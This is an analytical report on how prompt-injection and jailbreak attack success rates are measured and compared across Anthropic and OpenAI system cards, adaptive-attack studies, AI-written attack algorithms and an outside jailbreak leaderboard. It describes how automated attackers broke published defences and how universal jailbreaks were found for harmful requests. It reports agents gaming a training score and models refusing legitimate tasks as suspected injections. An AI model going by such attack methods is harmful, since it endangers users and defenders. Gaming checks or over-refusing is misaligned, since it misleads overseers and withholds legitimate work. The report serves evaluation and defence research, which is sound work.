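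Anthropic was still setting up the equivalent contest for Opus 5 when it published the card. The card does include tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. For the coding test, Shade had learned on an earlier set of models in the same 40 scenarios before Anthropic used it on the newest models. Those earlier models therefore helped shape the attacks, so a lower rate for Opus 5 than for one of them could partly reflect the same bias that a replayed collection introduces.

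## Successive system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI

A new system card accompanies nearly every major model, and readers compare the figures across cards to see whether models are getting safer. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had an attack success rate for prompt injection of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, had a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. These results come from different tests, so the large apparent fall is weaker evidence of progress than other comparisons in the cards.

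### Opus 4.5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5

The Opus 4.5 rates come from ART, the Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic later retired, and the Opus 5 rate comes from the 28-scenario benchmark that replaced it. The scenarios, the attacks and the number of attempts all changed. The kinds of attack may also have changed. The newer benchmark covers only indirect injection, but Anthropic published two ART charts for Opus 4.5, one limited to indirect injection and one that added direct injection and jailbreaks, which raised all the success rates.

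Interpolating between Opus 4.5's rates at ten and a hundred attempts gives about 39% for 15 attempts, which would suggest an apparent nineteenfold fall in risk. To learn how much of that fall is due to the models, an evaluator would have to run Opus 4.5 on the new attacks. Opus 4.8 has been tested on both benchmarks, since its May 2026 card still used ART, according to VentureBeat. But results from one shared model are not enough to convert scores between the benchmarks, because two models can score alike on one and very differently on the other.

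The Opus 5 card also gives Opus 4.8's rate on the new benchmark, 5.5% within 15 attempts. This is directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, since both models faced the same attacks with the same number of attempts, but the difference may rest on very few successes. Suppose Anthropic ran each of the roughly 40 attacks per scenario once and calculated the chance that a random 15 of them would include a success. A scenario in which one of 40 attacks worked would then count as 15/40, or 37.5%, and add 1.3 points to the average over 28 scenarios. In that case, the 2.0% could come from only two successful attacks and the 5.5% from four or five. Running each attack several times would make the rates more reliable, but there would still be only 28 scenarios.

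The older card reports ART attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every scenario had been equally easy to attack, the 4.7% rate would have risen to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The lower reported rates suggest that the successes were concentrated in some scenarios, and that in more than a third of scenarios all hundred attempts failed.

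Secondary sources can easily mislabel such figures. VentureBeat presented the same three Opus 4.5 rates as results from coding environments attacked by Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. But the card's table for that test gives 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200 with extended thinking (in which the model reasons at length before acting), and 0.7% and 17.5% without it. Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the June card for Claude Fable 5 lists success rates for coding attacks of 0.41% for the new model and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with the note "200 attempts/scenario". These are likely success rates per attempt, though a reader would probably take them as the chance of a success within 200 attempts. If the test still had 40 scenarios, the second reading is impossible, because a single broken scenario would count for 2.5%.

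### Reading Anthropic's results across and down

The table shows results from four of Anthropic's cards. Rates in brackets are for the same model with added safeguards, such as a classifier that detects injections. The Shade and browser results are for extended thinking. The Shade rates are all multiples of 1/40 for coding and 1/14 for computer use, which implies 40 and 14 scenarios respectively.

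| New model | Test | Scenarios | Attempts | New model's rate | Older model's rate in the same card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Tool use, fixed cases | 500 | 1 | 4.0% (0.6%) | Sonnet 4: 9.4% (0.8%) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Computer use, fixed cases | 70 to 110 | 1 | 22.0% (17.4%) | Sonnet 4: 25.7% (17.4%) |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Coding, Shade | 40 | 200 | 10.0% | Sonnet 4.5: 70.0% |
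| Opus 4.5 | Computer use, Shade | 14 | 200 | 0% (0%) | Sonnet 4.5: 85.7% (92.9%) |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Coding, Shade | 40 | 200 | 0% (0%) | Opus 4.6: 0% (0%) |
| Mythos Preview | Computer use, Shade | 14 | 200 | 21.4% (21.4%) | Opus 4.6: 78.6% (57.1%) |
| Mythos Preview | Browser, replayed human attacks | 148 | 10 | 0.7% (0%) | Opus 4.6: 80.4% (7.4%) |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 28 | 15 | 2.0% | Opus 4.8: 5.5% |

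Comparing rows of the table is misleading. On computer use, Opus 4.5 never failed in November, while its successor, Opus 4.6, failed in 78.6% of scenarios. Anthropic had written in the November card that Opus 4.5 had saturated the test and that the company would develop stronger attacks, so the increase is more likely due to them than to a less robust model. The same model, Sonnet 4.5, is listed at 22.0% in September on fixed cases and at 85.7% in November against Shade.

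Reading across a row is much safer, but some rows are stronger evidence than others. In the September card, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 failed 20 of the 500 tool-use cases and Sonnet 4 failed 47, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The computer-use gap of 3.7 points is about four cases. In a third test, where the model worked with simulated email, Slack and shared documents, Sonnet 4.5 was ahead by 0.9 points, or one case.

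With 14 scenarios, each one changes the rate by about seven percentage points. The apparent increase in Sonnet 4.5's vulnerability on computer use when safeguards were added, from 85.7% to 92.9%, is a difference of one scenario. Its one-attempt rate, which is based on many more attempts, fell from 14.2% to 9.1%. Opus 4.6 failed 11 scenarios and Mythos Preview failed three. The exact paired p-value for that difference is between 0.008 and 0.06, depending on which scenarios each model failed. Their one-attempt rates, 17.8% and 0.43%, strengthen the evidence for a real difference.

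A new system card may reuse an older model's score from an earlier card. The April card's figures for Opus 4.6 on computer use match, to the decimal, those that VentureBeat had reported from the February card. A new run with an adaptive attacker would be very unlikely to produce identical rates, so Anthropic probably reused the old ones. This avoids a costly rerun, and the comparison is still fair if Shade, the scenarios and the grader had not changed in the meantime. Labeling which scores are new would let readers judge the comparison.

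Professional red-teamers found the attacks in the browser row by working on Opus 4.6, so that row's improvement, which looks like the largest, may be overstated. In the April card, Anthropic marks Opus 4.6's score with an asterisk and warns that the attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.6 is a fairer comparison because the testers only replayed the attacks on it. At least one attack succeeded in 82 of the 148 environments for Sonnet 4.6 and in one for Mythos Preview. Sonnet 4.6 may share some of Opus 4.6's weaknesses, which would exaggerate the gap, but Mythos Preview clearly resists this set of attacks far better.

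These cards describe graders in less detail than attempts. The September and November cards name the grader for only one injection test, an earlier browser evaluation in which Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the attacks. Anthropic says this grader misses almost no successes but may flag some failures as successes, so the rates are more likely too high than too low. That test divided successes by the number of attacks each model encountered, because models take different routes through a website and some never open the page that holds the injection. The April browser test counted environments instead, so rates from the two tests do not belong in the same series.

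### A correction to the grading of ART

In the April card, Anthropic says that it and Gray Swan found and corrected grading problems in ART, and that the new numbers may differ from those in earlier cards. Opus 4.5's 63.0% predates the correction. ART results from before and after the correction may not be comparable, even with the same number of attempts.

The disclosure does not describe the problems or indicate whether they had raised or lowered the scores. Comparing an older model's scores under both gradings would isolate the effect, but the card shows its ART results in a chart, and the text beside it does not include both scores for any older model.

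Without the pair of results, readers cannot assume that a small grading fault had a small effect, because false positives accumulate over many attempts. Suppose the old grader wrongly counted 0.5% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors were independent. A model that resisted every attack would then have had a reported attack success rate of 0.5% after one attempt and 39% after a hundred, and correcting the grader would have lowered both to zero. The correction would have lowered a weak model's rate much less, because attackers would have broken that model anyway. The old grading could therefore have hidden part of a robust model's advantage.

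The November card contains a before-and-after pair for a different test, which measures whether Claude refuses malicious requests when it works as a coding agent. In the September card, Sonnet 4.5 refused 95.56% of overtly malicious requests. In November, Anthropic ran both models on a newer suite of 49 malicious prompts, each run ten times. Opus 4.5 refused 77.80% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 refused 63.06%, so the newer model was about 15 points better. Comparing Opus 4.5's November score with Sonnet 4.5's September score would make the newer model look about 18 points worse, because the change of test lowered Sonnet 4.5's score by more than 32 points.

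Anthropic also states that it had revised a handful of prompts in that suite since its previous card and that this slightly changed older models' scores. Without that disclosure, readers comparing the two cards would have found different scores for the same model with no explanation.

### GPT-Red, an attacker used for training and testing

OpenAI trains its models against the same automated attacker it uses to test them, which raises a further problem for its results. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes this attacker as a language model that works much like a human red-teamer, sending an injection, observing how the target responds and trying again.

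OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play against a varied group of defender models that learned at the same time. Each training scenario specified what the attacker controlled, such as the body of an email or the output of a tool, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. By the end of training, it could break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, as it had used earlier versions for each production model since GPT-5.3.

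GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI calculates its rates on held-out environments, so the model cannot have passed just by memorising the scenarios. However, it had trained against GPT-Red, the same attacker used in the test. GPT-Red finished its training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, so although it can reword an injection that fails, it has not trained against the finished GPT-5.6. The 0.05% therefore shows that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red's existing methods. A retrained GPT-Red, or an attacker with different methods, might do much better, as PAIR did against R2D2, the model trained to resist GCG.

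GPT-Red is a much broader attacker than GCG, which makes the low rate more meaningful. OpenAI tested it on a copy of Dziemian and colleagues' indirect-injection arena, with scenarios and goals that were not in its training. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also attacked a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another item worth over $100 and offer it also for $0.50, and cancel a customer's order.

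The arena result would be easier to interpret if OpenAI had said how many attempts the humans and GPT-Red each had. GPT-Red's high score also does not establish that it finds everything that people find. It broke 84% of the scenarios and the humans broke 13%, so the humans' successes could all be among the 16% that GPT-Red failed to break. That is unlikely, but OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many scenarios both broke. If GPT-Red broke nearly all the scenarios that the humans did, a model's resistance to GPT-Red would be a good sign that it would resist human attackers too.

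An average over GPT-Red's attacks also depends on which attacks GPT-Red uses most. An early version discovered "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, a new class of direct injection. OpenAI reports that these succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the true figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is near 10%, this class must make up a tiny share of the attacks averaged in the 0.05% figure, and a real attacker who knew about it would use it almost exclusively.

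OpenAI checked whether GPT-5.6 had become harder to attack only because it did less. It reports that general capabilities were unaffected and that the model did not start refusing legitimate requests. This is the right control for a model trained so heavily against one threat, because an overtrained model might treat ordinary obstacles as attacks.

### From GPT-5.6 to GPT-6

OpenAI published its system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), in October. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority among instructions from different sources, and scored 97.13% on indirect injection (attack success rates of 0.01% and 2.87%). A Chinese account of the card by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, adds scores of 99.79% and 95.80% for Luna, the model for free users.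 It also says that the tests used GPT-Red, so the doubts about a familiar attacker apply here too.

Sol's 0.01% and the 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol do not establish a fivefold improvement. The July figure is for GPT-Red's direct injections and the October figure is for an instruction-hierarchy test, and the two may use different attacks and scenarios. The number of attacks also matters at such low rates. If each model had faced 10,000 attacks, the comparison would be one failure against five, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

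Indirect-injection scores can mislead when they are joined into one series. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had exceeded 97% on several indirect-injection benchmarks for developer tools and browsing. In September, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article from the German IT company ctsd, put GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on indirect injection at 8.5%, a score of 91.5%. In October, GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13%. A difference between the tests is at least as plausible an explanation for these figures as OpenAI's models becoming almost three times as vulnerable over the summer and recovering within five weeks. The article also gives Claude Opus 5 a failure rate of 4.8%, whereas Anthropic's own card reports 2.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark and zero in 129 browser scenarios.

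The October card's best evidence of improvement concerns jailbreaks over several turns of conversation. According to 鲍's account, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both resisted these better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is in the same chart, at every attack budget (number of attempts) that OpenAI tested. Six months earlier, the GPT-5.5 card had given a single score for prompt injection, based on known attacks against connectors (links to outside services), and had not shown how results changed with more attempts, as VentureBeat noted in its comparison with the Opus 4.8 card.

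In the same account, OpenAI notes that, as a side effect, its newer models sometimes mistake an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. An agent that did this in ordinary work would leave legitimate tasks unfinished, but attack success rates do not measure this, so its injection score would still be excellent.

### Replacing saturated tests

Developers change their tests mainly because the old ones no longer distinguish between models. Sonnet 4.5 refused 98.7% of 150 malicious coding requests and Opus 4.5 refused all of them, a difference of two requests. Anthropic said it was working on harder cases. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored zero on Shade's coding test. Neither result means that the models are invulnerable, because a model with no failures in 40 scenarios could still have a true failure rate as high as 9% on similar scenarios. With no failures in 14, as Opus 4.5 had on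 computer use, the rate could be as high as 23%.

Harder tests also resemble real attacks more closely. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and the card replaces the September computer-use cases with Shade. OpenAI seems to be moving in the same direction. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on static and multi-turn jailbreaks, while the October card for Sol and Luna has only the multi-turn section.

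The retired tests can still detect regressions, where a new model does worse than an old one. Anthropic wrote in the Sonnet 4.5 card that its saturated single-request tests remained useful for this purpose. A new model suddenly failing ten of the 150 coding requests would be a clear warning, but only if someone still ran them. Keeping an old test for one more card would also give the new model a score on both the old and the new versions.

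A replacement test may not stay useful for long. The browser test in the April card was new because Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had both reached near-zero attack success rates on the previous one. The red-teamers' attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in four-fifths of the new test's environments, which left plenty of room to measure progress. But Mythos Preview failed in only one of 148 environments, so the test was already unable to distinguish it from a safer model when the card introduced it.

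## The same target tested again with stronger attacks

An attack success rate can rise sharply even though the model has not changed. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that new attacks succeeded 81% of the time against Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 11% for the best existing attack.

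The team used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates four work settings for an AI agent. Each scenario combines a legitimate task from the user with a harmful one hidden in data the agent reads. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the harmful task. CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in one setting, an office workspace, and then measured their success on the remaining user tasks.

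Without this split, the attackers could have tailored their wording to particular emails or calendar entries, and the 81% would then have applied only to those. The split covered the user's tasks, and the post does not mention holding out any harmful tasks. This is similar to a real attack, where the attacker chooses the harmful action but often cannot know what the user will ask for. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the team had not used to develop them.

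The rise from 11% to 81% is strong evidence that the first test understated the risk. Both tests used the same model, so the rise does not mean that the model got worse. It also does not show that the upgraded model was less safe than the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI found that the upgraded model resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor, but gives no result for the new attacks on the predecessor. Even that result would probably have made the predecessor look more robust than it was, because the team had designed the new attacks to beat the upgraded model. A fair comparison would have needed attacks designed with similar effort against each model.

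The post also reports an 80% success rate that is easy to confuse with the 81%. The 80% is an average over five harmful tasks, which are not the tasks behind the 81%, and it measures how often at least one of 25 attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the average was 57%.

Researchers testing image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel them, had already learned to distrust weak attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine recent defences relied on disrupting the gradients that attacks follow. They worked around this and broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Adaptive tests, which use attacks tailored to the defence, can also be too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*,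 broke thirteen defences whose developers had tried to test them this way.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied the same lesson to language models by attacking 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their automated attacks used the defended system's response to each input to improve the next attempt. One method searched for attacks by having a language model rewrite earlier attempts, and another trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning. They also used gradients against one defence and ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

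The table gives the best automated result for each defence. Where a defence can protect different models, the result is for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | How it works | Benchmark | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | AgentDojo | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | AgentDojo | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | HarmBench | 98% |
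| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | HarmBench | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Alpaca | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | AgentDojo | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detects injections | AgentDojo | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detects injections | AgentDojo | 94% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | AgentDojo | 71% |
| Model Armor | Detects injections | AgentDojo | 90% |
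| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | AgentDojo | 89% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model still repeats a secret key | OpenPromptInjection | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's static attacks, and Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues generally followed each paper's evaluation procedure, but they did not reproduce the original conditions exactly. They added benchmarks, and for AgentDojo they used 80 scenarios from three of its four settings. AgentDojo checks automatically whether the agent carried out the harmful task. For all the defences, the researchers also read the successful attacks to make sure that none had succeeded only by exploiting the scoring.

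The researchers deliberately did not match the original number of attempts. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario, and the reinforcement-learning attack ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each sample. They wanted to know whether a determined attacker could break each defence, so allowing many attempts was appropriate. But the difference from the original rates combines the effects of better attacks and more attempts, and separating them would require repeating the old attacks as many times as the new ones.

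One experiment does isolate the effect of knowing how the defence works. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model wasn't told how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when it knew the full design. The target and the search method were the same, so the extra 19 points probably came from that knowledge.

### The undefended model as a control

Nasr and colleagues also ran both kinds of test on models with no added defence. The table shows some of their AgentDojo results. "Static" is a fixed attack template supplied with the benchmark, and "adaptive" is the search with up to 800 queries.

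| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who tested a new defence only on that model could report an attack success rate of zero even if the defence did nothing. Similarly, the static attack succeeded 1% of the time against Meta SecAlign with Spotlighting, but only 5% of the time without it.

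In the static test on Gemini, PIGuard lowers the attack success rate from 30% to zero. Under adaptive attack it lowers the rate from 100% to 71%, so it gives some protection but much less than the static result suggests. PIGuard also reduces the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%.

The controls also complicate Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that the prompting defences made models no more robust than having no defence. That fits most of their results, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the adaptive rate from 75% to 47%, or from 60 of the 80 scenarios to 38. An unpaired z-test gives a p-value of about 0.0004, which remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 28 combinations of model and added defence. The researchers expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, in which case Spotlighting only made that model slower to break.

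### No successes in 720 runs, then three in five

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions so that the user does not have to approve each one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 runs succeeded against Claude Opus 5. The results for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were the same.

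With no successes in 720 runs, the upper end of the 95% interval for the true success rate would be about 0.5% if all the runs were independent. But ten runs of one scenario tend to have similar results. Treating the 72 scenarios as the independent units raises the upper limit to about 5%. Both limits apply only to scenarios like the ones Trajectory Labs chose, and not to different kinds of attack.

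Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and replayed them on newer models, so this was a static test for the models in the results. Even with auto mode off, the attacks succeeded against the new Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average, which would be two successes in 2,160 runs if the average covers the same three models. With so few successes to prevent, the test could not show how much auto mode helped. It was more informative about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for which the attack success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic review on.

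On August 26, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a new attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version worked in three of five runs, and that two configurations of a second version worked in three of five and four of five. Rehberger warned against treating these small samples as a general attack success rate. For three successes in five, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 15% to 95%. The headline figure of "up to 80%" in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* comes from the one configuration that worked in four of five runs.

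The two results are compatible, because an average over scenarios can stay very low while one attack works most of the time. If Trajectory Labs had included Rehberger's attack as a 73rd scenario and it had worked in six to eight of ten runs, the overall rate would have been only about 1%. Rehberger's few runs are enough to show that the weakness exists, but they provide little information about how often attackers in general would succeed. There is also some disagreement about whether the behaviour counts as a failure, as The Next Web reports that Anthropic told Rehberger it was working as designed.

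In another test of auto mode, the attacks stayed fixed while the defence improved. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic used them to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version had missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 8%.

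Anthropic reports a drop from 12% to 7%, but measured it partly on the attacks it had used to make the improvement. The result on unseen attacks is better evidence that the fix generalises, but it does not show how the new classifier would do against someone who studied it and looked for new weaknesses.

### Attacks designed by AI agents

Such a search takes skilled labour, which AI agents can now partly replace. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, had agents write new algorithms for GCG-style attacks, in which a program searches for a string that forces a chosen output. The agents started with the code and results of more than 30 existing attacks. An agent proposed an algorithm, ran it, looked at its score and tried again, about 100 times in all. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6.

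In one experiment, the agents practised by making three open models produce random sequences of ten tokens. Panfilov and colleagues then tested the best algorithms on Meta SecAlign 70B, a model that none of the agents had worked on, where the task was to make it output the word "Hacked" instead of answering the user's request. The best AI-written algorithms succeeded on all 50 held-out instructions, while the strongest existing attack, after automated tuning, succeeded on 82%. In a separate jailbreaking test on a safety classifier, the best AI-written algorithm succeeded 80% of the time and the best existing one 48%.

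The comparison has unusually good controls. Within each test, every algorithm was allowed the same number of floating-point operations and searched for a string of the same length. The researchers also tuned 25 of the older attacks, with 100 trials each. Tuning greatly affects the size of a claimed advance. In the first version of the paper, the strongest baseline on Meta SecAlign 70B reached 56%, and the reported advantage of the AI-written attack was 44 points, compared with 18 in the revised version.

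The older attacks still had some disadvantages. Panfilov and colleagues tuned them on only one model, while the agents practised on three. The researchers also removed the jailbreak-specific parts of several attacks to compare the underlying search algorithms, so a low score for one of these simplified attacks is not good evidence that the original is weak.

On random sequences, the AI-written algorithms had a lower average loss over five models than any older attack, which means they came closer to forcing the chosen output. But on Llama 2 7B, one of the practice models, a tuned version of GCG did better than all the AI-written algorithms in the comparison.

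### Choosing among a hundred versions

Each run produced about 100 versions, so the choice of which one to report could inflate the results. For the jailbreaking test, Panfilov and colleagues report the version with the highest success rate on the 40 test requests themselves. If 100 versions all had a true success rate of 62% and their results were independent, the highest score would be about 80%, or 32 successes, by chance.

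This is close to a worst case, because the versions faced the same requests and many differed only slightly. Even then, 62% would be well above the 48% for existing attacks, which is also the best of many. The selection therefore makes the exact size of the advantage more doubtful than its existence.

Selection had a tiny effect on the result for Meta SecAlign. The first version of the paper included one algorithm partly because it did so well on that model, and that algorithm scored 100%. The algorithm with the lowest training loss scored 98%, a difference of one instruction out of 50.

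Held-out tests also caught agents that gamed the training score. In one run, after Claude had run out of real improvements, it started each search from the best string it had already found. This cut the training loss from about 1.2 to 0.03 but did not help on held-out requests. GPT-5.5 found a subtler shortcut and put the target sequence into the starting string. This also worked on held-out sequences and gave the lowest test loss of any agent. But the shortcut algorithm did worse than the best tuned older attack on Meta SecAlign, so the problem became clear only when the researchers changed the task.

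The search that reached a 100% success rate on Meta SecAlign needs access to the model's weights, so not every attacker could run it. It also worked directly with tokens, and some of the resulting strings may turn into different tokens when someone enters them as text. These limits apply to the older attacks too, so they affect the size of the threat more than the comparison between attacks.

### The difficulty of repeating an adaptive test

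Panfilov and colleagues argue that attacks designed by AI agents should become the minimum test for any new defence. Automation makes such a test easier to repeat, but the result still depends on the agent. Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Claude, while GLM-5.1 failed to beat the best tuned older attack on random sequences. A laboratory that repeated the test next year with a newer agent could find stronger attacks and report a higher attack success rate for an unchanged model.

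Results from human attackers vary even more. Nasr and colleagues compared their contest with their automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries. But the human figure combines attempts by many people, and the search ran only once per scenario. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Whether people outperform the search therefore depends on how many people are included and which ones.

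The contest's success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. On one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7% succeeded with Spotlighting. The higher rate is more likely to come from differences in who submitted and how often than from Spotlighting making the model easier to attack. Participants varied in skill and chose how often to submit. The contest also gave prizes for the shortest successful attack, so someone who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions.

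Static tests avoid these problems because they use the same attacks every time. But the results for GPT-5 Mini show that a model can have no failures on a static test and still fail in three quarters of scenarios against an attacker who adapts.

In an adaptive test, a lower attack success rate for a newer model could simply mean that its attackers were less skilled or gave up sooner. To rule this out, the same team would have to attack both models with the same tools and similar effort.

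## Outside tests of many models under the same conditions

Several outside organisations now run different companies' models through one procedure, which comes close to testing them under the same conditions. FAR.AI published a detailed example in July 2026. Its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that its team broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack. The team used the same requests, attacks and grader within three weeks, so the gap can't come from the changes in testing that make developers' own scores hard to compare.

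### 1,500 attacks on each model

FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, such as personas, encodings and follow-up questions, mostly from public sources. It combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. Every attack was fixed in advance and could be used with any request. The base prompts were 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber threats.

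Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI used three stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four. It then tried those attacks on 24 new requests and kept the ones that succeeded on at least half. Finally, it ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain and counted any that succeeded on at least 75% as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

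| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI says that expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search. This understates the expert's advantage, because the expert set had only half as many attacks as the random set. The share of attacks that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6.3% in the random set to 77% in the expert set on Grok 4.5, and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between the two models also depends on the attacks used, since Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini in the random set but only 1.7 times as many in the expert set.

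A model can "hold" in this test and still give some harmful answers. GPT-5.6 Sol answered one of the cyber requests at least once in ten tries with no attack. The 75% threshold is also stricter in practice, because FAR.AI's grader missed about 24% of harmful responses in its validation sample. At that rate, an attack would have to actually succeed on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the grader missed 33%, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67%, below the threshold.

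Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology. The likelier explanation is that both services blocked at least 80% of unaltered biology requests before the model could answer. The miss rate could also help explain the result, but it can't have been that high for every attack, since the older Grok 4.3 had ten such jailbreaks.

The launch post calls the conditions "identical", which is nearly true. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of June 29 and the other three models in the week of July 13. The limit on each response was 128,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 30,000 for Grok 4.5 and 8,192 for Gemini, though FAR.AI found possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases under the lowest limit. In the first stage, it ran Claude and GPT at medium reasoning and the other two at high. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this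 difference favoured Grok and Gemini and can't explain why they did worse.

### The price of a jailbreak

For the two models that broke, the headline cost is the amount FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It did not stop at the first success. The *AI Security Leaderboard* report also estimates what an attacker who did stop would spend. This imagined attacker takes the attacks in random order, screens each one on eight requests, tests those that pass on 103 in all, and stops at the first that proves reliable. The expected cost is

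$$\bar c\,\big[K_1+\bar s\,(K-K_1)\big]\cdot\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot R.$$

$\bar c$ is the average price of an attempt, $K_1$ is 8, $K$ is 103, and $\bar s$ is the share of attacks that pass the screen. $|V|$ is the number of attacks available, and $w_v$ is the probability that attack $v$ passes both tests. $R$ raises the cost when the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, because an attacker is then less likely to find one early.

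By the launch post's method, breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain costs $24, while the estimate for the attacker who stops is $206. The post also says that $58 bought an attack that worked "across every domain", but an attack counted towards that figure if it was universal in at least one domain, and Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology.

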